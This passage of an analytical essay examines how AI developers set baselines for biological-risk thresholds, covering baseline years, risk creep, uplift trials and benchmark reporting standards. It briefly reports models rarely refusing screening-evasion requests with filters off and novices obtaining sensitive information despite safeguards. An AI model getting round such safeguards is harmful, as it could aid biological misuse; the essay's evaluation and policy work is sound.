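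Anthropic anticipated part of this problem in its first policy, in September 2023. In a footnote, it ruled out lowering a model's safety level because of other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It reasoned that the catastrophic risk from someone else's model would not make the same risk from its own acceptable. But the footnote still allowed Anthropic to lower the level if defenses improved or dangerous information became more widely available. Tying the baseline to a fixed year would have ruled out the second reason as well.

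A company can still rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did when it removed the year 2023 in February 2026. But stating a year forces the company to make the change in writing, where outsiders can see it. Anthropic now promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect and to record the differences in a changelog. How much this helps depends on the quality of the changelog. The blogger thezvi, who reviewed OpenAI's 2025 revision in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned readers not to rely on OpenAI's change log because it was incomplete.

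Outsiders can also check a dated baseline more easily. Anyone can find out which search engines and software existed in 2021, while only the company knows what its evaluators counted as "currently available". But outsiders also need to know how large an effect crosses the threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch's critique of the same revision, points out that OpenAI's High threshold for biology doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The invented example avoids this problem only because it includes a 10-point threshold.

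### Why 2021 or 2023?

No developer appears to have explained its choice of year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives no reason for choosing 2021, and the company's 2026 framework repeats the year without comment. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the 2025 revision, explains the main changes but does not mention the 2021 baseline. Anthropic did not explain its choice of 2023 either. The Frontier Model Forum reproduced both companies' wording in its brief and defended the use of a baseline year, but not these two years in particular.

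The most likely reason for choosing 2021 is that it was the last full year before ChatGPT. OpenAI comes closest to confirming this in its "net new" test, which gives the tools of 2021 as an example of what people can use "without access to frontier AI". If that is the reason, 2021 stands for a time before useful chatbots, even though GPT-3 was already on sale.

This explanation doesn't work for 2023. ChatGPT was public for the whole of that year, and both GPT-4 and Anthropic's own Claude 2 were available by September. The resources of January 2023 were noticeably worse than those of December, so an evaluator who takes the year literally has to pick a month.

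In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic measured misuse risk against "today's baseline." When it added a date in October 2024, it may have kept the year that "today" referred to, or it may have used the most recent complete year, which was also 2023.

A better reason would be that AI models existed in 2023 but were not yet dangerous. Anthropic believed something like this at the time. It judged that Claude 2 and similar models did not yet appear to present significant risks of catastrophe, and that although they sometimes gave hard-to-find information related to catastrophic misuse, they did so too unreliably to be of much use. If that judgment was right, people could do little with the tools of 2023, including AI, that they couldn't do in 2021, and the choice between the two years hardly matters for catastrophic misuse. This is a guess about Anthropic's reasoning, since the company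 has not offered it as a justification.

The choice matters more if the early models did help. If the first of the five invented models was already public in 2023, the 2023 baseline is 8%. The fourth model then adds 9 points, which is below the threshold, and only the fifth, which adds 12, crosses it. If the second model was also public, the baseline is 11%, the fifth model adds 9 points, and none of the five crosses the threshold. Moving the baseline forward two years can therefore have the same effect as the shifting goalpost, except that the shift happens once and anyone can see it.

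OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement, which uses researchers' productivity in 2024 as its baseline, raises the same issue. In April 2025, thezvi asked why OpenAI should get to "start the clock" in 2024. He thought that with a 2021 baseline, its models would already have been very close to the High threshold. This was an impression, not a measurement, but the logic is sound, because any help that AI gave OpenAI's researchers between 2021 and 2024 is part of the 2024 baseline and so doesn't count toward the threshold.

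There is a case for the later year, because a threshold that current models have already crossed can't warn of what comes next, and OpenAI wants this one to mark the point at which self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. But a company usually knows roughly how its current models would perform against a given year, so it could choose one that sets the threshold well above what they can do. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic did this, but without a stated reason for the choice, outsiders can't rule it out. Fixing the year protects against reinterpretation only after the company has chosen it.

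### Does it have to be a year?

The five-model example shows that someone has to track cumulative change, but not that the reference point must be a calendar year.

In fact, once someone has measured the 2021 baseline, the year drops out of the calculation. If 5% of novices succeed with the tools of 2021, then "at least 10 points above 2021" is the same requirement as "at least 15% succeed with the model". In general, for a baseline success rate *b* and a required gain *t*:

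*success with the model − b ≥ t is equivalent to success with the model ≥ b + t*

A fixed number is enough to prevent risk creep as long as the task and the participants stay the same. A threshold of 15% would have caught the fourth model without any reference to 2021. The year is still useful for explaining where the 15% comes from. It also specifies what to measure when evaluators switch to a new task and need a new value of *b*.

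A developer could also keep a running total of the gains from its successive models. In the example, the total reaches 12 points at the fourth model, the same as the gain over 2021. But each 3-point step is hard to measure, and the errors would accumulate. The developer could also report total risk alongside the increase. Anthropic now promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds relatively little to the risk from other developers' models.

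In March 2025, Anthropic was already using a model rather than a year as its reference for deciding when a full assessment was needed. It compared each model with the last one that had been fully assessed, which was not necessarily the previous release. A new assessment was due after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Suppose three updates each multiply effective compute by 1.7. The total increase is 2.9-fold after the second update and 4.9-fold after the third, so the third triggers an assessment.

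This prevents small steps from going untested, but the reference moves forward after every full assessment. It protected against risk creep because Anthropic used it only to decide when to test. To decide whether a model had crossed the threshold for CBRN weapons, the company still compared the model with the online resources of 2023. If Anthropic had used the last assessed model for that decision too, risk creep would have returned in larger steps.

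## What goes wrong as a fixed baseline ages?

The longer a baseline stays fixed, the less it resembles what people can do today without the model. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum objected that static standards don't account for how real threats change over time, in some cases for reasons unrelated to AI. An evaluator with an old baseline may credit a model with changes it didn't cause, or miss part of its effect. Once every leading model is far above the old baseline, a threshold based on it no longer separates them.

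OpenAI's 2021 baseline is about five years old. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework that contains it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting that framework, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The rewrite followed a breach at the AI platform Hugging Face and came as a new model, GPT-6 Astra, neared the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The age of the biology baseline does not seem to have prompted the rewrite.

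### Gains the model did not cause

Suppose that 5% of novices can complete a task with the tools of 2021. By 2026, better manuals, software and equipment have raised that to 15% with no help from AI. A developer then tests a model that adds nothing, so novices who use it also succeed 15% of the time. Against the 2021 baseline, the model appears to add 10 points, enough to cross the 10-point threshold in the earlier example.

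In the earlier identity, this is 10 = 0 + 10, so the whole gain comes from the change in resources. The developer would have to add safeguards to a model that makes no difference. Even if the safeguards worked perfectly, novices could go back to the manuals and still succeed 15% of the time.

The 10-point increase is real, as a defender of the fixed baseline can point out. Three times as many novices can do the task as in 2021, and a moving baseline would show only that the model adds nothing. This is a good reason to publish the figure and warn people about it, but not to restrict this model, because the remedy would have to involve the manuals, the equipment or the supply of materials. A developer could tell whether the model caused the increase by also measuring the no-AI baseline, which is 15% in this example.

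Limiting everyone's other resources to a 2021 archive would not solve the problem. A model trained in 2026 has learned from papers and manuals that appeared after 2021, so it could beat the archive just by repeating them.

### When defenses improve

A fixed baseline can also understate how much a model adds to risk. Suppose new defenses have cut the success rate without AI from 5% in 2021 to 1% today, and a model raises it to 13%. The gain is 8 points over the 2021 rate but 12 points over today's, so the model would exceed a 10-point threshold only if measured against a moving baseline. The gap is even larger in ratios, since 13% is 2.6 times the 2021 rate and 13 times today's.

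| What changed since 2021 | Success with 2021 tools | Success today without the model | Success with the model | Gain over 2021 | Gain over today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better non-AI resources | 5% | 15% | 15% | 10 points | 0 points |
| Better defenses | 5% | 1% | 13% | 8 points | 12 points |
| Both, in equal measure | 5% | 5% | 13% | 8 points | 8 points |

A fixed baseline overstates a model's present contribution if the task has become easier without the model and understates it if the task has become harder, so it isn't always the cautious choice. In the last row, the baselines agree because the changes in resources and defenses since 2021 cancel out.

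One could reply that the policy was only meant to stop the total from rising more than 10 points above its 2021 level, and 13% is within that limit. That reading is consistent, but it lets the model's added risk offset safety improvements that other people made. If a government introduced a defense to make misuse rarer than it was in 2021, a return to the 2021 level would mean that goal had not been met.

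A better reply is that a developer shouldn't rely on defenses it doesn't control, because they can lapse. The developer could then test the model as if the new defenses did not exist. If novices with the model would reach 17% under those conditions, the gain over the 2021 baseline is 12 points and the model crosses the threshold.

Many tests' results would not reflect the defenses. A written exam about laboratory problems gives the same result whether or not suppliers check their customers, because those checks affect only people who try to buy something. OpenAI's baseline refers to the tools of 2021 and doesn't mention obstacles. In its May 2025 brief, the Frontier Model Forum recommended judging feasibility across the whole supply chain, including existing protections, many of them unrelated to AI. An evaluator who follows that advice has to decide which year's protections to assume, as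 well as which year's tools.

### How tools and defenses have changed since 2021

Both kinds of change have happened in biology, though their size is unclear. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) attributes many biological challenges to causes independent of AI, including globalization, ecological change and scientific advances. This only partly supports the Forum's objection, because OpenAI was also writing about natural outbreaks. Scientific advances are more relevant to a misuse baseline than ecological change, which can make an outbreak more likely without making a novice better at laboratory work.

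Biological software is an example of such an advance. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) cites a model trained on genomes, described in *Nature* in March 2026, that can predict the effects of genetic variation and support design at the scale of a genome. Many biological tools are openly available, but advanced ones often require expertise in both biology and computing, because users have to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write scripts and interpret technical outputs. A novice working alone might therefore do little better with 2026 software than with 2021 software.

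AI agents, systems that can plan and operate other software, could change that. The Forum cites a June 2026 assessment by RAND, a US research institute, which found that agents can already do some initial selection and operation of biological tools.

Combining AI with other new tools makes it harder to say how much of a gain comes from AI. Suppose 5% of novices succeed with the resources of 2021, 6% with new biological software alone, 8% with an AI agent alone, and 15% with both. An evaluator who adds the software first credits it with 1 point and the agent with 9, while one who adds the agent first credits it with 3 points and the software with 7. Neither has made a mistake. Their answers differ because 6 of the 10 points gained appear only when novices have both tools.

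The distinction between chatbots and biological software is also becoming less clear. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's latest general-purpose models matched or beat specialized models on most of its computational protein tasks, although they remained weak at predicting a complete protein structure. If OpenAI's own results hold up, a model like this might add little for an expert who already has today's specialized software, but much more for one who has only the tools of 2021. An evaluator who wants a no-AI baseline also has to decide whether to remove the specialized models, since they are AI too.

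Search engines have changed as well. Google began showing AI-written answers above its ordinary results in the United States in May 2024. Comparing a chatbot with a search engine can now mean comparing two language models, whereas in 2021 the search engine mostly returned links to pages that people had written. This change widens the gap between the undated search engines in OpenAI's Tier 1 and the 2021 tools in its Tier 2.

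There is less evidence about laboratory services. The Frontier Model Forum mentions cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, as an example of infrastructure that is becoming more automated and easier for outsiders to access. But it gives no prices and writes mainly about what AI agents might do with such services in the near future. This somewhat supports the idea that access has improved, but not that laboratory work has become cheaper.

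One defense the Forum cites is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check what customers request. It reports that upgraded screening tools can detect some AI-altered sequences of concern, but that screening has to keep adapting. In June 2026, an open letter called for mandatory screening and record keeping. OpenAI also listed better screening among the improvements that biodefense needs. These calls suggest that coverage was still incomplete, so it would be bold to assume a fall as steep as the invented one from 5% to 1%.

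Some defenses may also work better against people without AI than against people with it. The Frontier Model Forum cites RAND experiments from July 2026 as evidence that safeguards built into individual biological tools are unlikely to be enough, because AI agents may get around them. Such a safeguard could lower the baseline while barely affecting people who use the model, which would increase the model's uplift over today's resources.

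None of this evidence compares novices' success rates on the same task with 2021 tools and with today's non-AI tools. Without that comparison, it's hard to know how large the misattribution is, or even whether the fixed baseline overstates or understates what a model adds today.

### When every leading model is over the line

Suppose 5% of novices succeed with the tools of 2021, and three new models raise this to 40%, 60% and 80%. The gains are 35, 55 and 75 percentage points. All three models cross a 10-point threshold and get the same rating, even though twice as many novices succeed with the third as with the first.

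The baseline is only partly the cause. The gains over 2021 still rank the models correctly, and the developer loses that information only by turning each gain into a yes or no. A fixed 15% threshold that isn't tied to any year would cause the same loss.

OpenAI's biology ratings now look much like this example. At least five of its models are rated High: GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-Rosalind-6, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The published reasons for these ratings are mostly test scores and caution, not measured uplift over the tools available in 2021.

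OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, released with the model in March 2026, says the company is "continuing to treat" the model as High, as it did GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI supported this with four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The tests compared the models with scientists, and none measured how novices did with and without a model.

- On virology troubleshooting, every model in the comparison beat the median expert score of 22.1%.
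- On open-ended questions about published laboratory procedures, every model fell short of the experts' consensus score of 54%.
- On multiple-choice questions about practical know-how, both GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking beat the experts' 80%, but only if refusals count as correct answers.
- On troubleshooting of unpublished procedures, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored slightly above earlier models.

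The expert scores therefore did not distinguish GPT-5.4 Thinking from GPT-5.2 Thinking on any of the first three tests. The tests are useful evidence of what the models know, but a model can beat an expert on a test without enabling a novice to do the expert's work. The tests also don't use the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's threshold.

GPT-Rosalind-6 is a biology version of GPT-6 Astra for organizations that OpenAI approves. OpenAI published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) on October 30. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the two models have the same trained parameters, but GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% on a test of biological risk knowledge and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%. Refusals probably explain much of the difference, since GPT-6 Astra declined 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 declined 9.4%.

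OpenAI's indicative mark for High on this test is 80%. If refusals count as correct, GPT-Rosalind-6 reaches 85.0% and passes the High mark on three of four tests. Counting refusals as correct is a sensible precaution, because someone might get past the safeguards. But the adjusted score estimates knowledge the model may be withholding, and it still doesn't measure uplift.

OpenAI was more definite about the next two models, writing in its November 2026 system card that it had "determined" that both meet the High threshold for biology (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The firmer wording does not seem to reflect a jump in ability, since thezvi notes that results on the High-level biology tests got slightly worse. SecureBio, in its independent *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), likewise found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biological capabilities.

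SecureBio considered a problem with safeguards its most consequential finding. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested with OpenAI's separate biological filters turned off, rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them, and the variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. The High rating measures capability, so it can't reflect these differences. For models already rated High, differences in safeguards may matter more than small differences in test scores.

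A developer can partly restore the ability to tell models apart by adding a higher threshold. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it had rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High but not Critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, designated GPT-6 Astra the company's first Critical model. The Critical threshold soon stopped separating OpenAI's new models, because GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both met it in November and OpenAI has no level above it.

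In biology, the Critical threshold could still separate future models. thezvi doubted, without much confidence, that the GPT-6.2 models deserved a Critical rating. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes harder tests that OpenAI is also trying. In one, a model must predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public. Those results are on neither the 2021 internet nor today's, so the choice of baseline year should matter less than in a test of published knowledge. Another test grades new computational methods separately for accuracy and novelty. Both tests are exploratory, and neither measures how much a novice gains.

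### When a threshold only has to be crossed once

A threshold may not need to separate the leading models. It may be meant to trigger safeguards once and keep them in place, like a rule requiring sprinklers in buildings above a certain height. The Frontier Model Forum argues that an "if-then" structure like this avoids both investing in safeguards too early and adding them too late. If the threshold is only meant to determine when to add safeguards, it hasn't failed just because later models also cross it.

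OpenAI's practice partly fits this description. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI applied the biology safeguards it had already described for GPT-5. It didn't need a new measurement of uplift over the 2021 baseline to justify keeping them.

The reply works if the same safeguards are good enough for every model above the threshold. In the example with gains of 35, 55 and 75 points, suppose safeguards remove 90% of each gain. The remaining gains are 3.5, 5.5 and 7.5 points, all below the 10-point threshold, so the developer can treat the three models alike. If the safeguards remove only 80%, the remaining gains are 7, 11 and 15 points, and the safeguards are enough for the first model but not for the other two. A single High rating would not show this difference, so the developer would need either a higher threshold or the gains themselves.

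The threshold can also remain useful for models that aren't at the frontier. A small, cheap model may still be below the threshold after all the leading models have crossed it. When its successor crosses, the developer learns that the new model needs safeguards that the larger models already have.

But keeping the safeguards on makes sense only if the model's own contribution triggered them. If the 10-point gain came entirely from better manuals and equipment, keeping them on prolongs the mistake. Refusals can also get in the way of legitimate research, and GPT-Rosalind-6, which refuses less than GPT-6 Astra, is available only to approved organizations. The burden on other biologists is easier to justify if the refusals withhold something a novice couldn't get elsewhere. Keeping the safeguards on also doesn't help in the example with better defenses, where the model gained only 8 points over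 2021 and never crossed the threshold that would have turned them on.

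## What have uplift experiments compared AI with, and what did they find?

Most published uplift trials in biology compare people using an AI model and the internet with people using only the internet as it was at the time, which is closest to a no-AI baseline. The early trials found no clear benefit from 2023 models. More recent trials found that AI helped novices a great deal with computer tasks but only modestly, if at all, in a real laboratory.

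Trials are a minority of the evidence. The Frontier Model Forum has published what it calls a non-exhaustive list of 18 public documents from 2023 and 2024 on biological safety evaluations. Six involve a controlled study, and twelve involve a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators give to the model itself. A benchmark has no control group, so developers often use human experts' scores as the baseline.

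### The early trials

In RAND's 2024 study, 45 participants with varying experience of biology and language models worked in groups to write plans for a hypothetical attack. RAND randomly assigned each group to use either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model, which Peppin and colleagues list as unspecified. Plans from the groups with the model did not score significantly higher. Because participants worked in groups, the study compared fewer than 45 independent results.

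OpenAI's January 2024 study was larger, with 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates. Participants looked for information relevant to biological threats, using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, a model from March 2023. OpenAI found no statistically significant uplift.

That finding does not rule out a substantial effect. If OpenAI split the undergraduates evenly, each group had 25 people. Suppose the outcome had been success or failure, and 20% of the control group had succeeded. A trial of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 58%, but it would miss a rise to 40% about two times in three.

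Anthropic reported "minor uplift" over internet access for Claude 3, released in March 2024. Anthropic didn't specify the number of participants, and Peppin and colleagues could not tell whether the result was statistically significant. They concluded in 2024 that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond what internet access already allowed. That conclusion was reasonable given these trials, but it applies only to models from 2023 and early 2024.

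OpenAI's figures from later in 2024 were different. The blog Planned Obsolescence pieced them together from several company documents about GPT-4o, released that May. On long-form biology questions, novices scored 20–30% with only the internet and 50–70% with the model's help. Experts with the internet scored 30–50%, so novices with GPT-4o did at least as well as experts without it. This evidence is weaker than a full trial report because the ranges are wide and OpenAI never described the test in one place.

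### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

All of these studies tested what people could write down. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what novices could do in a physical laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and most were very short or had ten or fewer participants.

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked alone on five tasks. The researchers gave them objectives but no instructions, so they had to find a method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks used harmless stand-ins.

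The control group of 76 could use search engines, online textbooks, scientific papers and videos, and could read discussion forums but not post in them. The researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI-written answers in search results, as well as email and messaging, so that nobody could ask another person for help. The other 77 participants had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally filter requests. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to a group.

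This is a no-AI baseline from mid-2025. The trial compared it with a collection of models, which grew when OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7. The trial therefore measured what leading AI models added as a group. It can't show how much any one developer's model added to what rival models already offered.

#### The main result

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to about 2.6 times what it was with the internet only.

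| Task | With AI | Internet only | Difference | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory skill | 81.8% | 77.6% | 4.2 points | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| First core task (growing cells) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 points | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Second core task | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 points | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Third core task | 18.2% | 11.8% | 6.3 points | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Final measurement task | 10.4% | 6.6% | 3.8 points | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
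| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 points | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The differences come from unrounded rates. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The final measurement task has the largest ratio, but its difference is less than a third of the difference for growing cells.

The cell-growing task came closest to a clear result. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, a statistically significant difference. This is suggestive, but the researchers tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. Leaving out people who attended fewer sessions can also upset the balance that random assignment creates.

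#### The later estimate of 1.4

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all.

The same statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32 for completing the three core tasks, although the raw ratio was 0.79, because it uses each task's results to adjust the estimates for the others. There were only nine successes on the main outcome, so the better results on other tasks pulled the estimate above 1. This adjustment is more sensible if AI helps about equally with all the tasks, but participants' chat logs suggest that it didn't. The AI models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often recommended the wrong materials for the second core task.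 Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome, which they had registered in advance.

The AI group had a more consistent advantage in partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed each of 21 steps. People with AI also finished the cell-growing task about six days earlier on average.

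#### How much the trial can rule out

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because the actual rates were far lower, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its result is decent evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on these tasks, but poor evidence against a moderate one.

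Participants may also not have used the models well. Around 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. However, people who used the models more were not noticeably more successful at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

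The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it covers only part of what a real project would need. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because both the models and people's skill in using them are improving. The newest model, Claude Opus 4.1, became available only four days before the trial ended, and all of the models are now more than a year old.

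### Larger gains on computer-based tasks

The results were very different when novices worked only on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with language models to novices with only internet resources on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant problems. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved problems. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only internet resources (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

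Experts using only the internet had also taken four of the problem sets, and novices with AI outscored them on three. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so these novices also didn't get as much out of the models as they could have. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The gap between this trial and the laboratory one most likely comes from the kind of task. A model can often supply the full answer to a problem on a screen, but a novice in a laboratory who has a correct answer still has to carry it out by hand, notice when something looks wrong and try again. The two trials also scored different things. An accuracy score can give credit for partly correct work, while the laboratory trial's main outcome could not. The baseline doesn't explain much of the gap, because both control groups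 had the internet without AI. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, because Zhang's interval starts at 2.63 and the interval for a typical laboratory task ends at 2.62.

So a developer could report a large or a small uplift from the same model and baseline, depending on whether it ran the trial on computers or in a laboratory. The computer-based result is more relevant to planning and design, and the laboratory result to hands-on work.

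### Why low control scores make ratios unstable

The laboratory trial's main result shows how much a ratio can depend on the control group. The table below keeps the AI group at 4 successes among 77 people and changes only the number of successes in the control group. The first row is the real result.

| Successes among 76 people without AI | Control score | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
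| 5 | 6.6% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |
| 4 | 5.3% | −0.1 points | 0.99 |
| 3 | 3.9% | 1.2 points | 1.32 |
| 2 | 2.6% | 2.6 points | 1.97 |
| 1 | 1.3% | 3.9 points | 3.95 |
| 0 | 0% | 5.2 points | Infinite |

The AI group's success rate was about a fifth lower than the control group's. If two fewer people in the control group had succeeded, the AI group's rate would have been about a third higher instead. If four fewer had succeeded, AI would have appeared to quadruple the success rate, even though the difference between the two groups' rates would have risen by only about 5 percentage points.

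The instability comes from dividing by a small number. On the cell-growing task, where 42 people in the control group succeeded, two fewer successes would have moved the ratio only from 1.25 to 1.31. A standard approximation makes the same point for chance variation in general. If *a* of *n*₁ people succeed with AI and *b* of *n*₂ succeed without it, then

*standard error of the logarithm of the ratio ≈ √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)*

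When success is rare, 1/*a* and 1/*b* are much larger than the other two terms, so the precision depends mainly on the number of successes rather than the number of participants. The standard error is about 0.65 for completing all three core tasks and 0.13 for growing cells, although the same 153 people attempted both. The 95% interval therefore extends from the estimated ratio in each direction by a factor of about 3.6 for the core tasks and about 1.3 for growing cells.

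A control group can also score too low because its members had too little time, poor tools or no reason to try hard. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that such human baselines can lead evaluators to overstate a model's risk. A larger trial reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct this bias.

The GPT-4o figures from 2024 show how much the result can depend on the control group's score. Suppose novices with the model score 60%, the middle of the reported range. The ratio is 2 if the control group scores 30% and 3 if it scores 20%, and both control scores are within the reported range. A developer whose policy called for stronger safeguards at a ratio of 2.5 would have to add them only in the second case, even though novices with the model score the same in both.

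A ratio alone also doesn't show how well either group did. If Zhang's 4.16 is a simple ratio of average accuracies, the control group averaged at most 24%, because the AI group can't have exceeded 100%. But scores of 80% and 19% would give about the same ratio as scores of 8% and 2%, and would be much more worrying.

Low control scores are hard to avoid in this field because the tasks that matter most for severe misuse are ones that novices can hardly do without help. Using an older baseline would probably lower their scores further. One solution is to measure progress through intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did, since many more people complete an early step than a whole task. Another is to run a larger pilot study, which can show before the main trial that almost nobody in the control group will succeed.

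### When human scores replace a control group

Developers can easily repeat a benchmark and usually automate it, so it is much more practical than running an eight-week trial for every new model. To interpret the model's score, they compare it with the scores of people who took the same test. If the model matches experts, developers may infer that it could give expert-level advice to a novice.

That inference assumes that novices can get the knowledge out of the model and put it to use. In practice, a benchmark score can overstate or understate how much a model helps them. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their strong results on biology benchmarks, where leading models were already outscoring experts, yet novices with those models did little better in the laboratory than novices without them. GPT-4o may be a case where the score understated the help. Planned Obsolescence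 noted that OpenAI later reported a score of about 0% for GPT-4o working alone on what seems to have been the same long-form test on which it had helped novices reach 50–70%. OpenAI may have changed the questions or the scoring, but if it didn't, the model's own score would have given no sign of a large uplift.

#### The o1-preview tests

The same blog post was mainly about o1-preview, a model OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI had concluded that the model could not meaningfully help novices create biological threats, and cited three multiple-choice tests as evidence. The post argued that such tests support this kind of conclusion only if they are clearly easier than helping a real novice and the model clearly fails them.

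On the first test, which involved finding errors in written laboratory procedures, the final version of o1-preview scored 81%. OpenAI's report did not include a human score, but the test's creators had published one of about 79% for experts who could use Google, so the model roughly matched them. On the second test, about practical know-how that papers often omit, a near-final version scored 69%. OpenAI again gave no expert score, so a reader can't tell whether 69% is a failure or better than most experts would do.

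The model was clearly behind the experts only on the third test, which asked about multi-step laboratory workflows. It scored 39%, about halfway between guessing (20%) and the experts' 60%. The experts had specialized software and the model didn't, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from knowledge and how much from tools.

#### Novice scores and the date of the comparison

A novice score can be more useful than an expert score for ruling out a danger. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test that is much easier than real laboratory work. A model that scores below 60% is then very unlikely to give expert-level help, but one that scores higher might, so the developer needs to test it further.

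McCaslin and colleagues also note that human scores are a steadier reference than the latest models' scores, because models keep improving. They warn that comparing each model only with other models could lead to "ratcheting", or risk creep in a benchmark.

However, even human scores depend on when people took the test. The experts who scored about 79% used Google in 2024 or earlier, and experts who could use today's AI models would probably do better. If a developer repeated the test with such experts, its own model would need a higher score to count as "expert-level", even if the model had not changed. Developers can avoid this by keeping the old score as a kind of fixed baseline, but they rarely describe it as one.

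### What developers should disclose

STREAM is a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks in the documents developers publish with new models. It is meant to make comparisons like these easier to check. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria. A reviewer scores a report on each criterion, giving it a full point, half a point or nothing.

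If a developer compares its model with people, the standard asks for:

- the number of people, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them
- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty, and any differences between their test and the model's
- the time they had and the time they typically took, the resources they could use and their incentives to do well

A developer that has no human comparison should explain why and offer another way to interpret the score, such as the judgment of a panel of experts. The model report itself has to include all of this, even if someone else has already published it. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to include the 79% expert score in its report on o1-preview.

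The standard also asks developers to state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. Choosing them beforehand makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result. Developers can leave out sensitive details if they share them with an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, that can vouch for them.

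The standard's criteria for human comparisons don't specifically include the date of the test. In one of its examples of good reporting, 15 experts had eight hours and unrestricted internet access apart from AI assistants. A reader would know what kind of resources the experts had, but not whether they were using the internet in 2023 or 2025. Reporting the year would help anyone comparing results over several years, and it would take developers almost no effort.

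STREAM evaluates only reporting quality, so a developer could get full marks for clearly reporting a bad test. It also applies mainly to benchmarks. For uplift trials, McCaslin and colleagues offer preliminary guidance based on interviews with people who have run them. They note that a trial lasting a few days may miss what novices could learn over months, and that harmless stand-ins may behave differently from what they replace. They recommend stating such limitations openly and piloting the task before recruiting many participants.

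Anthropic's controlled trial for its Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, has been cited as valuable evidence that may be less useful if outsiders can't examine how the company produced it. The trial was about acquiring and planning biological weapons, so there are good reasons to keep some details private. But the number of participants, the control group's resources, both groups' scores and the uncertainty in the results would reveal little that helps an attacker. Hong and colleagues published all of these for their own study, along with their analysis code.

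### Has any trial used its developer's baseline year?

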